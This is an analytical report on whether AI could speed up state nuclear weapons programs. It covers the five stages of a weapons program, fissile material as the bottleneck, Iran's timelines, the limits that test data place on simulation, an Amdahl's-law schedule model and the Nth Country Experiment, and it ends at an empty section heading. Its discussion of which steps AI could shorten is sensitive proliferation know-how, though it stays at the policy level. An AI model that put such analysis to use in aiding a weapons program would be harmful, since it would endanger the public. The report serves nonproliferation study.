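# Expert assessments of whether AI could speed up state nuclear weapons programs

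## What a state needs to build a nuclear weapon, and what AI help would mean

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Nine states have them now. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, which has always helped governments trying to prevent a tenth state from getting them. A weapons program needs rare material, large plants and people with hands-on experience. Nonproliferation specialists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) changes this, and in particular whether it could help a government build a weapon sooner or keep the effort secret for longer.

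According to Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), most academic work on AI and nuclear weapons deals with command and control, strategic stability and escalation. Little of it is about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help a state acquire the bomb. Much of what specialists say about this is therefore argument and informed judgment, and hardly anyone has tested the claims about states.

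### Five stages

A useful map of the work comes from Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation with sponsorship from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They divide the making of any weapon of mass destruction into five stages. For a nuclear weapon these come to the following:

1. **Research and development**: the science and engineering, from basic research up to processes that work at pilot scale.
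2. **Acquisition**: getting hold of source materials, specialized equipment and the plant to use them in.
3. **Production**: scaling up, which here means above all making fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires.
4. **Weaponization**: turning that material into a usable weapon through design, fabrication, assembly and testing.
5. **Delivery**: developing or buying a missile, aircraft or other means of getting the weapon to its target.

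A state has to complete all five stages, so saving time at one stage speeds up the program only if that stage was holding up the others. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which stage that is.

### Fissile material as obstacle and warning sign

For most of nuclear history, a state that wanted a nuclear weapon has mainly needed the ability to produce fissile material. Bajema and Zarka call getting and processing this material the "fundamental challenge" and say it takes vast resources and infrastructure. They point out that AI cannot itself produce uranium or plutonium fit for a weapon.

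The two sites that produced nuclear material for the American wartime program cost about twenty times as much as the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium enrichment plants, $390 million for Hanford, the plutonium site, and $74 million for Los Alamos, the laboratory. The ratio could differ for another program, since the Americans were inventing enrichment as they went and paid for several rival methods at once. A state starting today would know which methods work, but it would still have to build the plant.

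Producing the nuclear material is also hard to hide, because enrichment and the reprocessing of used reactor fuel to extract plutonium either give off detectable emissions or need large buildings. Weaponization, by contrast, can be done in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Allison and Herzog explain that inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on the material, both to constrain states that might seek a weapon and to warn everyone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, runs the inspections and monitoring known as safeguards, which are meant to show whether a government is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses.

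This approach has failed before. Inspectors concentrated on sites governments had declared and largely missed Iraq's secret program until 1991. The IAEA later gained wider inspection powers, but only in states that consent to them.

Iran shows how the main obstacle can change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It also cites a US intelligence estimate that the remaining steps, known as weaponization, would take a year. The agencies assumed Iran could do both at once, so the total was about a year. On those figures, a tool that halved the time needed for weaponization would not have gotten Iran a bomb any sooner, because producing the uranium would still have taken at least a year.

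By May 2025 the position had reversed. The United States had left the deal, Iran had expanded its enrichment, and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make the uranium for one weapon. In April 2022 a State Department official had estimated that weaponization would take about a year. If both estimates were right, weaponization accounted for nearly all the remaining time, and saving a month on it would have brought the bomb a month closer. Weaponization is also the hardest part of the work for outsiders to detect.

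How much time AI could have saved Iran is uncertain. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but did not explain his assumptions. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, has said that before June 2025 Iran could likely have built warheads within six months. Official and expert estimates of the same task differ by about half a year even without AI, so any estimate of the months AI would save is subtracted from a baseline that is uncertain by at least that much.

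The State Department official said that the one-year figure took account of "assessed knowledge gaps" and Iran's fastest reasonable path to closing them. AI might plausibly help with these gaps, but they are of different kinds. IAEA reports have indicated that Iran lacks a viable weapon design, and it may also lack enough experience in producing uranium metal. Calculation and reading can contribute to a design, but experience with a difficult metal is largely tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgment that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, made the same distinction when discussing Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. He said in a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald (2026) that knowledge can't be bombed, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". One of the main disputes is whether AI could replace some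 of that lost know-how.

### What a government could gain

A terrorist group that wanted a nuclear weapon would lack nearly everything it needed, including fissile material, facilities, trained people and a place to work undisturbed for years. A government can hire physicists and engineers, build facilities and wait a decade for results. Some governments also have test records and design data that no outsider has seen. Explaining basic nuclear physics to a government with these resources would not help it. AI would have to help in some other way, such as by letting it finish sooner, build a better weapon, hide its program more easily or spend less.

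A state could get some of these gains without the others. Better simulation might improve its later warheads without helping it build the first one sooner. A more efficient enrichment plant could be smaller, and so harder to find, or it could be the same size and finish enriching the material sooner. The claim that AI helps proliferation can refer to any of these effects, and each needs its own evidence.

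Bajema and Zarka define *uplift* as AI giving novices skills and knowledge they could not otherwise obtain. *Raising the ceiling* means that AI adds to the capabilities of actors who are already skilled and well funded, such as advanced states. Many other authors use uplift more broadly, for the extra capability any actor gains from AI. In that sense, raising the ceiling is the kind of uplift that matters for governments.

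Both definitions compare an actor with AI to the same actor without it, and a state can already do a great deal without AI. If a chatbot correctly answers a hard question about nuclear engineering, that is some evidence that it could help a novice who could not have found the answer, but very little evidence that it could help a ministry with a hundred engineers who already knew it. Bajema and Zarka report a remark from their interviews that an actor who needs AI for basic technical questions is probably in no position to use the answers.

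They also ask why a proliferator would bother using AI, a question they think others skip. Scientists solved many of the technical problems of weapons development decades ago, by methods that still work. A government would have to expect enough novelty, speed, secrecy or effectiveness to justify the computing, data and specialist staff, as well as the risk of trusting an unfamiliar tool. People who build advanced AI systems also seldom work on the same team, or even in the same institution, as people who know nuclear engineering, and the rigid compartments of a secret program would make it harder to bring them together. These are fair cautions about bespoke systems, but they apply less to a general-purpose assistant that an engineer can use with little preparation.

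### Predictive and generative AI

That difference between bespoke systems and general assistants roughly matches a division between two families of AI. *Predictive AI* consists of models trained on specialized data to do one well-defined task. For instance, a physicist might train one to approximate in seconds the result of a simulation that takes hours. Laboratories and companies have used such tools for more than a decade. These models need large amounts of relevant, carefully prepared data, which is often proprietary and, in weapons work, often secret.

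*Generative AI* produces text, code, images or designs. The best-known generative AI systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of mostly public material and can address almost any subject. They are expensive to develop but cheap to use. In September 2025, Bajema and Zarka stressed that such models sometimes make things up and that a user without expertise may not notice. Developers have made the models considerably more capable since then. The shortage of data is harder to fix, because a better model does not by itself give anyone access to a classified archive.

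The two families increasingly overlap. A developer can give a general model access to a private database or train it further on specialist material, and some scientific systems combine both approaches. The distinction still helps sort claims about states. A rich government with its own data can build custom models of either type, while a poorer one will mostly rely on what it can download or buy. A finding about a public chatbot therefore doesn't carry over to a weapons laboratory's own simulation tools, or vice versa.

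### Three kinds of state, and their strategies

"States" is too broad a category for most of these questions. The established weapon states already have fissile material, tested or otherwise trusted designs, and in some cases decades of experimental data. For them, AI help would mean new or improved warheads, cheaper maintenance or faster manufacture. This would not increase the number of nuclear-armed states, but it could fuel an arms race among the existing nine.

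*Threshold states* have no nuclear weapons but have much of the technology and knowledge needed to make them. AI would matter for these states if it shortened the remaining work or made that work harder to detect. Iran before June 2025 is the obvious example.

The third group is *states starting from little*, which have no means of making fissile material and few people who have ever handled it. They have the most to learn and so, in principle, the most to gain from AI instruction. But they also have to develop all of their production capacity, and instruction is the smaller part of that problem. Across all three groups, the states with the best data for training specialized models tend to be the ones that least need a new design.

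How a government goes about the job matters as well. The political scientist Vipin Narang, in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), argued that scholars had spent their effort on why states seek nuclear weapons and neglected how. Three of his strategies recur in the AI literature:

- **Hedging** is building up the technology, usually under the legal cover of a civilian program, while putting off the decision to make a weapon.
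- **Hiding** is pursuing a weapon in secret, in the hope of presenting the world with a finished arsenal.
- **Sprinting** is racing for a weapon openly and as fast as the country's economy and scientists allow.

Narang's fourth strategy, sheltered pursuit, depends on a powerful ally that tolerates the program, as the United States tacitly did with Israel's in the 1960s. In his later book, Narang uses a series of yes-or-no questions about security threats, alliances, domestic consensus and vulnerability to intervention to work out which strategy a state that wants the bomb will choose, according to the review in NDU Press (2024). Technology is only one factor in this account, and a government under a superpower's protection may gain little from better ways to hide its program.

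"Hedging" describes a government's choice and "threshold" its technical position, so the two groups overlap but are not identical. In an interview for MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang named Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran as hedgers, countries that "put the pieces in place" so they can act quickly if they decide to. Japan has a large civilian nuclear industry and Saudi Arabia has a young program, so the same AI tool would have different effects in each country.

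A state's strategy also determines which gains from AI matter to it. A sprinter wants speed and has little to hide, while a hider may accept a slower program if it is harder to detect. AI could bring a hedger closer to a weapon without breaking any treaty, which would make hedging more valuable and an eventual decision to build a weapon harder to foresee. States can also change strategy. Allison and Herzog expect hedgers to move towards hiding if the chance of detection falls, and they argue that governments once put off by the difficulty of building a bomb may come to think it feasible. Bajema and Zarka give more weight to political will, strategic calculation and tolerance of risk, and doubt that a new tool changes a government's mind.

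### The setting in 2026

The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated their combined inventory at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reported that all nine continued to modernize their arsenals. It also reported hints of a growing role for nuclear weapons in the defence strategies of several states that have none of their own. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

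The main legal barrier to new weapon states is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers in the treaty commit to pursuing disarmament. The parties review the treaty every five years. On 22 May 2026 they ended a four-week conference without agreeing on a final document, the third such failure in a row, though the treaty's obligations still apply. A paragraph stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons contributed to the latest failure, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

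Iran has become the hardest case to assess. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025 and went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, and Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June that collapsed within weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) recounts that by September they were trading limited strikes again. US intelligence agencies said publicly in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, and US and Iranian officials have said this year that it has not resumed enrichment. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that after two months of fighting the US estimated Iran would need roughly a year to build a bomb. In October the Congressional Research Service called the current timeline for weaponization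 unclear.

Inspectors cannot settle the matter, because Iran has not let them back into the sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA believes that Iran's enriched uranium is still in the country, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is a relatively short step from weapons-grade. The agency is also looking for an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, seen by Reuters, in which the agency told its member states that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

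## Which tasks AI could speed up, from design to fissile material

A nuclear weapons program needs physicists to calculate how a device should behave, programmers to write control software, machinists to cut parts and operators to keep a plant running for years. AI helps most with tasks where it has plenty of relevant data to learn from and someone can quickly check the answer.

The evidence on which tasks AI could speed up consists almost entirely of engineering arguments. Specialists reason from what AI already does in other industries and what a weapons program needs, and they disagree about how well those uses would transfer to weapons work.

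### Design knowledge

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the bomb has no essential secret. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood this before their first test in July 1945. The physics was becoming common knowledge, and although some parts of the design were complex, nobody had good reason to think a determined government would fail to work them out.

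If Panda is right, a tool that supplies knowledge removes a barrier, but not the main one. Still, Los Alamos took more than two years to work out the complex parts, and a tool that shortened that work could matter even if the work didn't depend on any single secret.

Bajema and Zarka write that the basic science is in the open literature, where AI can easily find and organize it, while critical design details remain highly classified. A language model trained on open text can therefore help a design team a good deal by finding relevant papers in several languages, explaining unfamiliar fields, checking derivations and carrying out long calculations.

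AI may also be able to derive unpublished results from published physics. Allison and Herzog think this weakens sceptics' common argument that language models cannot go beyond the science in their training data. Writing in 2025, they cited research in which models produced new proofs, reaction mechanisms and algorithmic shortcuts. AI has since produced much more original mathematics. In Allison and Herzog's worst case, the most advanced systems could rival a whole weapon design team within a few years.

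Mathematics is a favorable case, however, because a reader or a proof-checking program can confirm a proof just by examining it. A weapon design depends on measured facts, such as how materials behave under extreme conditions, and on experience of what earlier designers tried and had to abandon. Where that information is secret, a model trained only on public text lacks it. The model can estimate a missing value from theory, and the estimate may be accurate, but the user cannot tell how accurate. Outsiders' writing about weapons also mixes sound physics with guesswork, and a model learns from both.

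Bajema and Zarka suggest that AI could help less experienced states search large bodies of data for design knowledge, or reverse-engineer a design. They expect it to be of limited use to advanced nuclear states, which have already refined their designs, and to states without access to classified data. Those two groups include nearly every government, leaving only inexperienced states that have obtained another country's classified information. Such a state could benefit a lot, because language models are good at sorting through large numbers of unfamiliar technical documents. Bajema and Zarka warn that theft of this information could become more likely as weapon states digitize their design information and bring AI into their weapons systems, because both changes give foreign hackers more to steal.

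### Why a simulation needs real data

Weapon designers rely heavily on simulation because test explosions are expensive, politically damaging and hard to hide. A simulation code typically divides an object into many small pieces and solves the equations of physics for each piece over many short time steps. No code includes all the physics, so developers simplify processes that are too small or too fast to compute directly, and they adjust some numbers until the results match measurements.

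AI can speed this up considerably through surrogates, predictive models that stand in for a slow code. A surrogate learns from thousands of the code's runs and lets designers try many more variations. Hopes for this kind of work are high in civilian science. Lowry (2025) writes in *DOE Should Develop AI-Based Foundation Models Fused with Traditional Computational Methods* that a report from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that combining large AI models with traditional computation could bring a "paradigm shift" in scientific discovery.

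A surrogate may copy the slow code poorly, though, which the designers can discover by running both programs on a few cases and comparing the results. The slow code may also be wrong itself. If the surrogate copies it accurately, the two programs will agree, so someone has to compare the results with an experiment to find the error, a step engineers call validation.

A small invented example shows why more computing does not help. Suppose a team has measured some quantity at settings 1, 2 and 3 and obtained readings of 1, 2 and 3. It wants to know the reading at setting 10, which it cannot measure. The simplest model is y = x, which gives 10. Another model is

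y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/100.

The extra term is zero at all three settings the team has measured, so this model also fits the data perfectly, but it gives about 15. A faster computer would not help the team choose between the two models, because no measurement favors either one. In practice, physical theory rules out many formulas, and a good physicist would be suspicious of the second one here. But theory often leaves more than one candidate, and those that remain may differ most in the conditions nobody has measured.

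*Nuclear Testing*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, states that countries that have tested weapons can calibrate their codes against actual test data. According to the National Academies, the advanced simulations that American weapons designers use require deep expertise in several sciences, as well as experimental data to validate the models and measure their uncertainty. A state that has never tested a weapon may have a code, or an AI surrogate, that predicts correctly, but its designers cannot distinguish those predictions from equally precise wrong ones.

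Even a long record of past tests may not be enough to maintain warheads without new ones. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* argues that some serious faults in American weapons were found only through nuclear tests, and that designers need test data to develop their codes and their judgment. The essay criticizes the US program that maintains warheads without nuclear testing. NTI, by contrast, reports that countries are confident they can maintain their existing arsenals this way. The disagreement is about whether decades of old test data are enough, and a state with no test data is in a much worse position.

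The most detailed account of how AI models cope with this problem is the National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), a chapter of the report that Lowry describes. It covers Energy Department science such as reactors, fusion and climate, rather than weapons. The committee expected scientific models to extrapolate to new physical conditions eventually but called this ability "largely aspirational" in practice. Performance fell when a problem differed from the training data, which were often sparse, noisy or biased. Models have improved since then and may extrapolate more accurately, but users still need measurements to check whether they do.

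The committee suggested that where real data are scarce, scientists could supplement them with synthetic data from simulators they have already validated. This doesn't help a state that has never tested a nuclear weapon, because it has no validated simulator of a nuclear explosion. If it trains an AI model on its own simulations, the model will reproduce any mistakes in them.

An unvalidated model can still be useful. The National Academies say that when a model fails validation in some conditions, scientists can restrict it to advisory or exploratory work in those conditions. Weapon designers could likewise use AI to narrow their options and choose which experiments to run. They can also physically test parts of the process without a nuclear explosion and check their code piece by piece.

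A government might also decide that it does not need an accurate prediction and choose a cautious design with wide margins, accepting a heavy, wasteful weapon. The United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. The lack of test data is therefore a serious handicap for a state that wants compact or novel warheads, but a smaller one for a state that would settle for a crude bomb. However, AI could contribute less to a crude bomb because it needs the least simulation.

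### Who has the data

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT and a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, writes in another essay in the Federation of American Scientists volume that AI could shorten the design cycle for nuclear weapons, as it might for drugs, but only with substantial data on how the weapons perform. He therefore predicts that "the rich will get richer". The United States has the world's largest collection of such data, and Russia, Britain and France might also benefit.

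Long thinks that without such data and heavy investment in modeling, AI is unlikely to change the chances that new states acquire nuclear weapons or that existing nuclear states build larger and better arsenals. He sees one possible exception in China, which can afford the computing and modeling but has a much smaller test record than the United States or Russia. If China obtained more data or returned to full-scale testing, it could advance its designs far faster than the superpowers did decades ago.

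The same reasoning limits what AI offers established nuclear powers. Allison and Herzog suggest that it could help them achieve breakthroughs such as a pure-fusion warhead, which would not need a fission explosion to set it off. No country is known to have such a weapon, so their archives are unlikely to include data from a test of one. The more a new design differs from tested ones, the less useful the old data is for checking it. Long's argument is therefore strongest for maintaining and refining weapons that resemble those already in the stockpile.

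Bajema and Zarka see a potentially greater effect on countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than on established powers, which seems to be the opposite of Long's conclusion. This is partly because Long writes about warhead design, while they also count help with manufacturing, production and supply chains, where a newcomer has more to learn. But they also report in the same study that states with strong technical expertise, especially those with secret data of their own, stand to gain the most from AI. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different gains. AI could be more useful overall to an established power and still do more to bring a newcomer closer to its first bomb.

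The shortage of data could ease. A state might get data from an ally, steal it or carry out its own tests, though a test would probably end any secrecy. Allison and Herzog also think the limits imposed by training data may change once models produce original science. That could reduce how much data a design team needs, but the team would probably still need a measurement at the end, since the difficulty is in confirming an idea.

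### Ordinary engineering

Much of the work in a weapons program is ordinary engineering that involves little secret physics, such as writing software to control machinery, preparing drawings, inspecting parts, scheduling deliveries and finding out why a pump keeps failing. The data argument is far weaker here, because civilian industry does the same work and has published an enormous amount about it. Engineers can also quickly see whether software runs or a part fits, so they can use an unreliable assistant and discard its bad answers.

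General-purpose models have improved most at software. By late 2026 they can write, test and repair large programs with little supervision, and they often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In September 2025, Bajema and Zarka's study described AI agents that could do such work unaided as something developers were still interested in building. Its caution about what an ordinary user can get from a general model is now out of date for software. A country with few good programmers could now produce the control and analysis software for a large plant with a much smaller staff.

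The gains in manufacturing are more conditional. Bajema and Zarka think AI could automate repetitive and error-prone processes, especially in developing states. Combined with robotics and 3D printing, it might also speed up prototyping and reduce the size of production sites. The experts they surveyed were more doubtful about the most sensitive parts. Even with a perfect drawing, a workshop needs suitable machines and material, and its operators need experience with metals that civilian factories seldom handle. Civilian data do not help much to make up for a lack of that experience.

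An inexperienced team may gain the most from AI in troubleshooting, since it can lose months to a fault that a veteran would recognize in an afternoon. An AI model trained on the engineering literature can list likely causes and suggest what to check first. This works if somebody has written about a similar fault, and if the workers can describe what they see and carry out the repair. Describing and repairing a fault takes some tacit knowledge, and Bajema and Zarka add that automation can create a new need for such knowledge, because teams have to learn how to work with the new systems.

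Large programs also put a lot of effort into coordination, such as making sure that one group's parts match another group's drawings. AI agents can track thousands of such details. A secret program would have more trouble using them this way than a car company would, because it divides information into compartments to limit access, and a coordinating system that could read every compartment would undo that protection. Its managers would also be reluctant to send their plans to a foreign company's servers, so they would depend on models they could run themselves.

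### Weapons-relevant skill as a commercial by-product

Allison and Herzog argue that AI tools for weapons programs can emerge even though AI companies are not trying to build them. Specialized AI follows demand, they say, so nobody is likely to make a model that optimizes reactor cores if no industry wants one. But developers of general-purpose models earn more if their models are good at mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning of every kind, and this may make the models good at weapons problems too. In their example, a model meant for spreadsheets or drug discovery acquires a latent ability to work on the geometry of explosives.

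Investment in scientific AI supports the first part of this argument. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes considerable funding for AI across the whole scientific process, from reading the literature to running experiments. Startups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs want to connect AI agents to automated laboratories that design and test hypotheses in materials science and biology without human input. Allison and Herzog also expect most governments to find citizens who already know how to use commercial AI. They point to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations.

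Even a capable AI model may lack the data it needs to help design a warhead. Drug companies pay for measurements of molecules because they can sell the resulting drugs, but no comparable market pays anyone to measure and publish what a warhead designer needs to know. Bajema and Zarka expect commercial AI to overlap with weapons work mostly in chemistry and biology, and significantly less in the nuclear field, which is more tightly regulated, less commercial and slower to change. Data can be a problem even when they aren't secret. The National Academies list flawed or limited training data among the main obstacles to using large AI models in science generally.

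The by-product claim is convincing for ordinary engineering, where the commercial and weapons tasks are often the same. It is much less certain for work that only weapons programs do. Allison and Herzog infer the models' ability to work on explosives from their general scientific skill, and do not cite a test of that ability. Even if the inference is right, a model that can work through a specialized problem still lacks the measurements needed to check its answer.

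### Fissile material

The fullest case that AI could help with fissile material comes from He and Degtyarev (2023), in *AI and atoms*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They looked at how civilian industries use AI and asked which of those uses could carry over to producing nuclear material. They sorted the possibilities into three groups:

- **Anomaly detection**: a model learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when readings depart from it, so that staff can fix a machine before it breaks down. The same technique can detect cyberattacks.
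- **Automated optimization**: a model predicts how changes in a process will affect the product, then searches for the combination that works best. Companies use this in production, design and logistics.
- **Automated discovery**: a model finds new methods or materials, as AI has done with protein structures and algorithms.

He and Degtyarev conclude that AI has significant potential to raise output, cut costs and improve safety. Of the three uses of AI they discuss, they think discovery is the most powerful in the long run, because it might lead to new ways of separating isotopes. In 2023, however, they found few industrial applications of AI for discovery that were ready for use in this field, or even for a feasibility study.

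Allison and Herzog think language models could also guide decisions about enrichment plants, reactors and the reprocessing of spent fuel. They say 3D printing might let a state avoid trade controls by making some of the equipment itself. But they accept that the time needed for design shrinks much faster than the time needed for production, and that "material throughput and physics impose hard stops".

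He and Degtyarev's method shows that a technique is plausible but not how much time it would save, since a tool that works in a chemical factory may be more or less useful in an enrichment plant. They also say that their claims about detection and optimization depend on having data from the machines in question. They therefore advise governments to control the transfer of production data and advanced computing equipment rather than AI algorithms, which they describe as available all over the world and practically impossible to control. The people who see the most promise in AI thus agree with the sceptics that data is important.

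A state that already runs an enrichment plant collects data every day that AI could use to reduce breakdowns or raise output. A state without a plant has no operating data of its own until it has built one, and by then much of the wait is over. Even for the state with a plant, the gain may be modest. In a hypothetical example, a plant that needs 12 months to make enough material for one weapon would need about 11 months if AI raised its output by 10 percent.

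Building the plant faster would be a larger gain. General-purpose AI could plausibly help with the engineering, which includes drawings, control software, schedules and a long period of finding and fixing faults. But workers also have to pour concrete, install equipment and wait for deliveries. He and Degtyarev write mainly about production and don't estimate how much time AI would take off construction.

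### How faster tasks change the schedule

A simple formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, connects the speed of one task to the length of a whole program:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the schedule that AI can affect, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up that share. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

In a hypothetical 60-month program, weapon design takes 15 months, engineering the plant takes 18, and building and running the plant takes 27. The teams do these jobs one after another, and AI makes design five times faster. Design is a quarter of the schedule, so p = 0.25 and s = 5. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.75 + 0.05), or 1.25, so the program takes 48 months, a year less than without AI.

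A much better AI would save little more time. If design became fifty times faster instead of five, the program would still take just over 45 months, because the other 45 months of work would not change. Doubling the share of the schedule that AI can affect, while keeping the fivefold speed-up, would bring the total down to 36 months. Once AI is fairly good at one task, extending it to other tasks therefore saves more time than making it even faster at the first.

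In real programs, these jobs usually overlap. A government in a hurry would have its physicists work on the design while its engineers built the plant. In the invented program, the 15 months of design would then fit within the 45 months needed to produce the material, so the whole program would take 45 months without AI. Making design five times faster would save no time, just as faster weaponization would not have gotten Iran a bomb sooner under the 2015 deal. Design would therefore not count towards p, which includes only tasks that delay the end of the program.

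The result changes if AI also halves the time needed to engineer the plant, from 18 months to 9. The table gives the length of the hypothetical program in each case.

| What AI speeds up | Jobs done in sequence | Design done alongside the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 months | 45 months |
| Design, five times faster | 48 months | 45 months |
| Design, five times faster, and plant engineering, twice as fast | 39 months | 36 months |

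In the right-hand column, all nine months saved come from plant engineering, where a modest improvement saves more time than a dramatic one in weapon design. Progress in general-purpose engineering tools may therefore matter more to a state starting from little than anything AI can do with nuclear physics. The nine-month saving depends on the untested assumption that AI could halve the engineering time for such a plant.

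The formula leaves out mistakes. If the designers relied on a bad simulation and discovered the error only after the material was ready, fixing it could take up all the time AI had saved. Checking AI's work also takes time, so measuring only how fast the model produces an answer overstates s.

A threshold state in Iran's position of May 2025 would have little left to do except weaponization. If that work would take 12 months and AI doubled the speed of half of it, the state would finish in nine months. If the state needed most of those 12 months to learn to make parts from an unfamiliar metal, AI might affect only a sixth of the work, and the same doubling of speed would save one month.

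## What past weapons programs show about knowledge and new tools

The best evidence on how long it takes to design a nuclear weapon without secret information comes from an American experiment. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and US officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the chance that an unknown number of other countries would follow. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American warheads, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only published literature.

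### The Nth Country Experiment

The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published what the US government has declassified about the project. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon that a small nation could build in small numbers to gain influence abroad. They could use Livermore's computers and unclassified technical support, but not secret material. They and the committee overseeing them communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

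The work took three years instead of the one Livermore had expected. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The two remaining physicists finished their draft report that December, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the design went through a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. James Frank, a veteran weapon designer at the laboratory, later told the two physicists that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. The device was too big for a missile but would have fit in an airplane or a truck.

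Three person-years is very little compared with the labor in a whole weapons program. If that figure is typical, AI can save little design labor, and a modern rerun with AI models would need a comparison team without them. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, and put the participants in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. A government without such people might take much longer, and AI could save it more labor. Three person-years may also be too high an estimate. The team passed over a simpler kind of weapon that it could have designed much sooner, partly because the harder problem was more appealing. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

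The team also took the most expensive parts of a program for granted. Its imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. An appendix listed plutonium production as the major expense, at about $60 million to build the facilities and $10 million a year to run them. Running them would take several hundred staff, compared with the two or three people who could design the weapon.

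Outsiders cannot check how good the design was because government reviewers blacked out most of the report, including its main conclusions. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the physicists' confidence in their result, but the reviewers also removed so much of Eby and Germain's critique that its objections are unclear. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test but saw "no way" to say the same of a thermonuclear weapon. This fits the view that a lack of test data matters more for advanced warheads than for a crude bomb.

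### From a design to a working weapon

Livermore's early history is a reason not to read too much into success on paper. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two test devices fizzled, and one failed to knock over the tower it stood on. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, uses this case to show that trained people with full access to secret documents can still fail for lack of experience. He adds that the newcomers had insisted on novel designs and materials, so inexperience was only part of the problem.

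The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh applied it to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article based partly on interviews with American weapon designers. They argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because building a bomb takes practical skills that exist only in the people who have them. If those people died without training successors, a later generation would have to relearn the skills almost from the beginning.

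In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi describe how badly physicists underestimated the difficulty of building the atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

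Their main historical evidence comes from attempts to copy the American atomic bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but copying the device still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on the original, and also took longer than the Manhattan Project.

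Neither case isolates the effect of missing know-how. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. If the wait for plutonium set the schedule, the four years are weak evidence of how long the bomb's designers needed. Dennis explains that Britain developed a somewhat different device because it feared that a weapon assembled in flight, as the American one was, might arm itself. This safety choice may explain some of the British delay.

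MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that nothing in their research rules out people building a crude device reasonably quickly if they are willing to take short cuts. They say South Africa did this to some extent. Their argument is therefore weakest for a country's first simple bomb, which is the case that matters most for proliferation.

Dennis concludes, more modestly, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a program but will cause more early failures, raise costs and delay the result. He sees the delay as useful to other governments, since it gives them time to notice and respond. A tool that helped engineers learn with fewer failures would shorten that time.

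### Small teams, stolen plans and bad management

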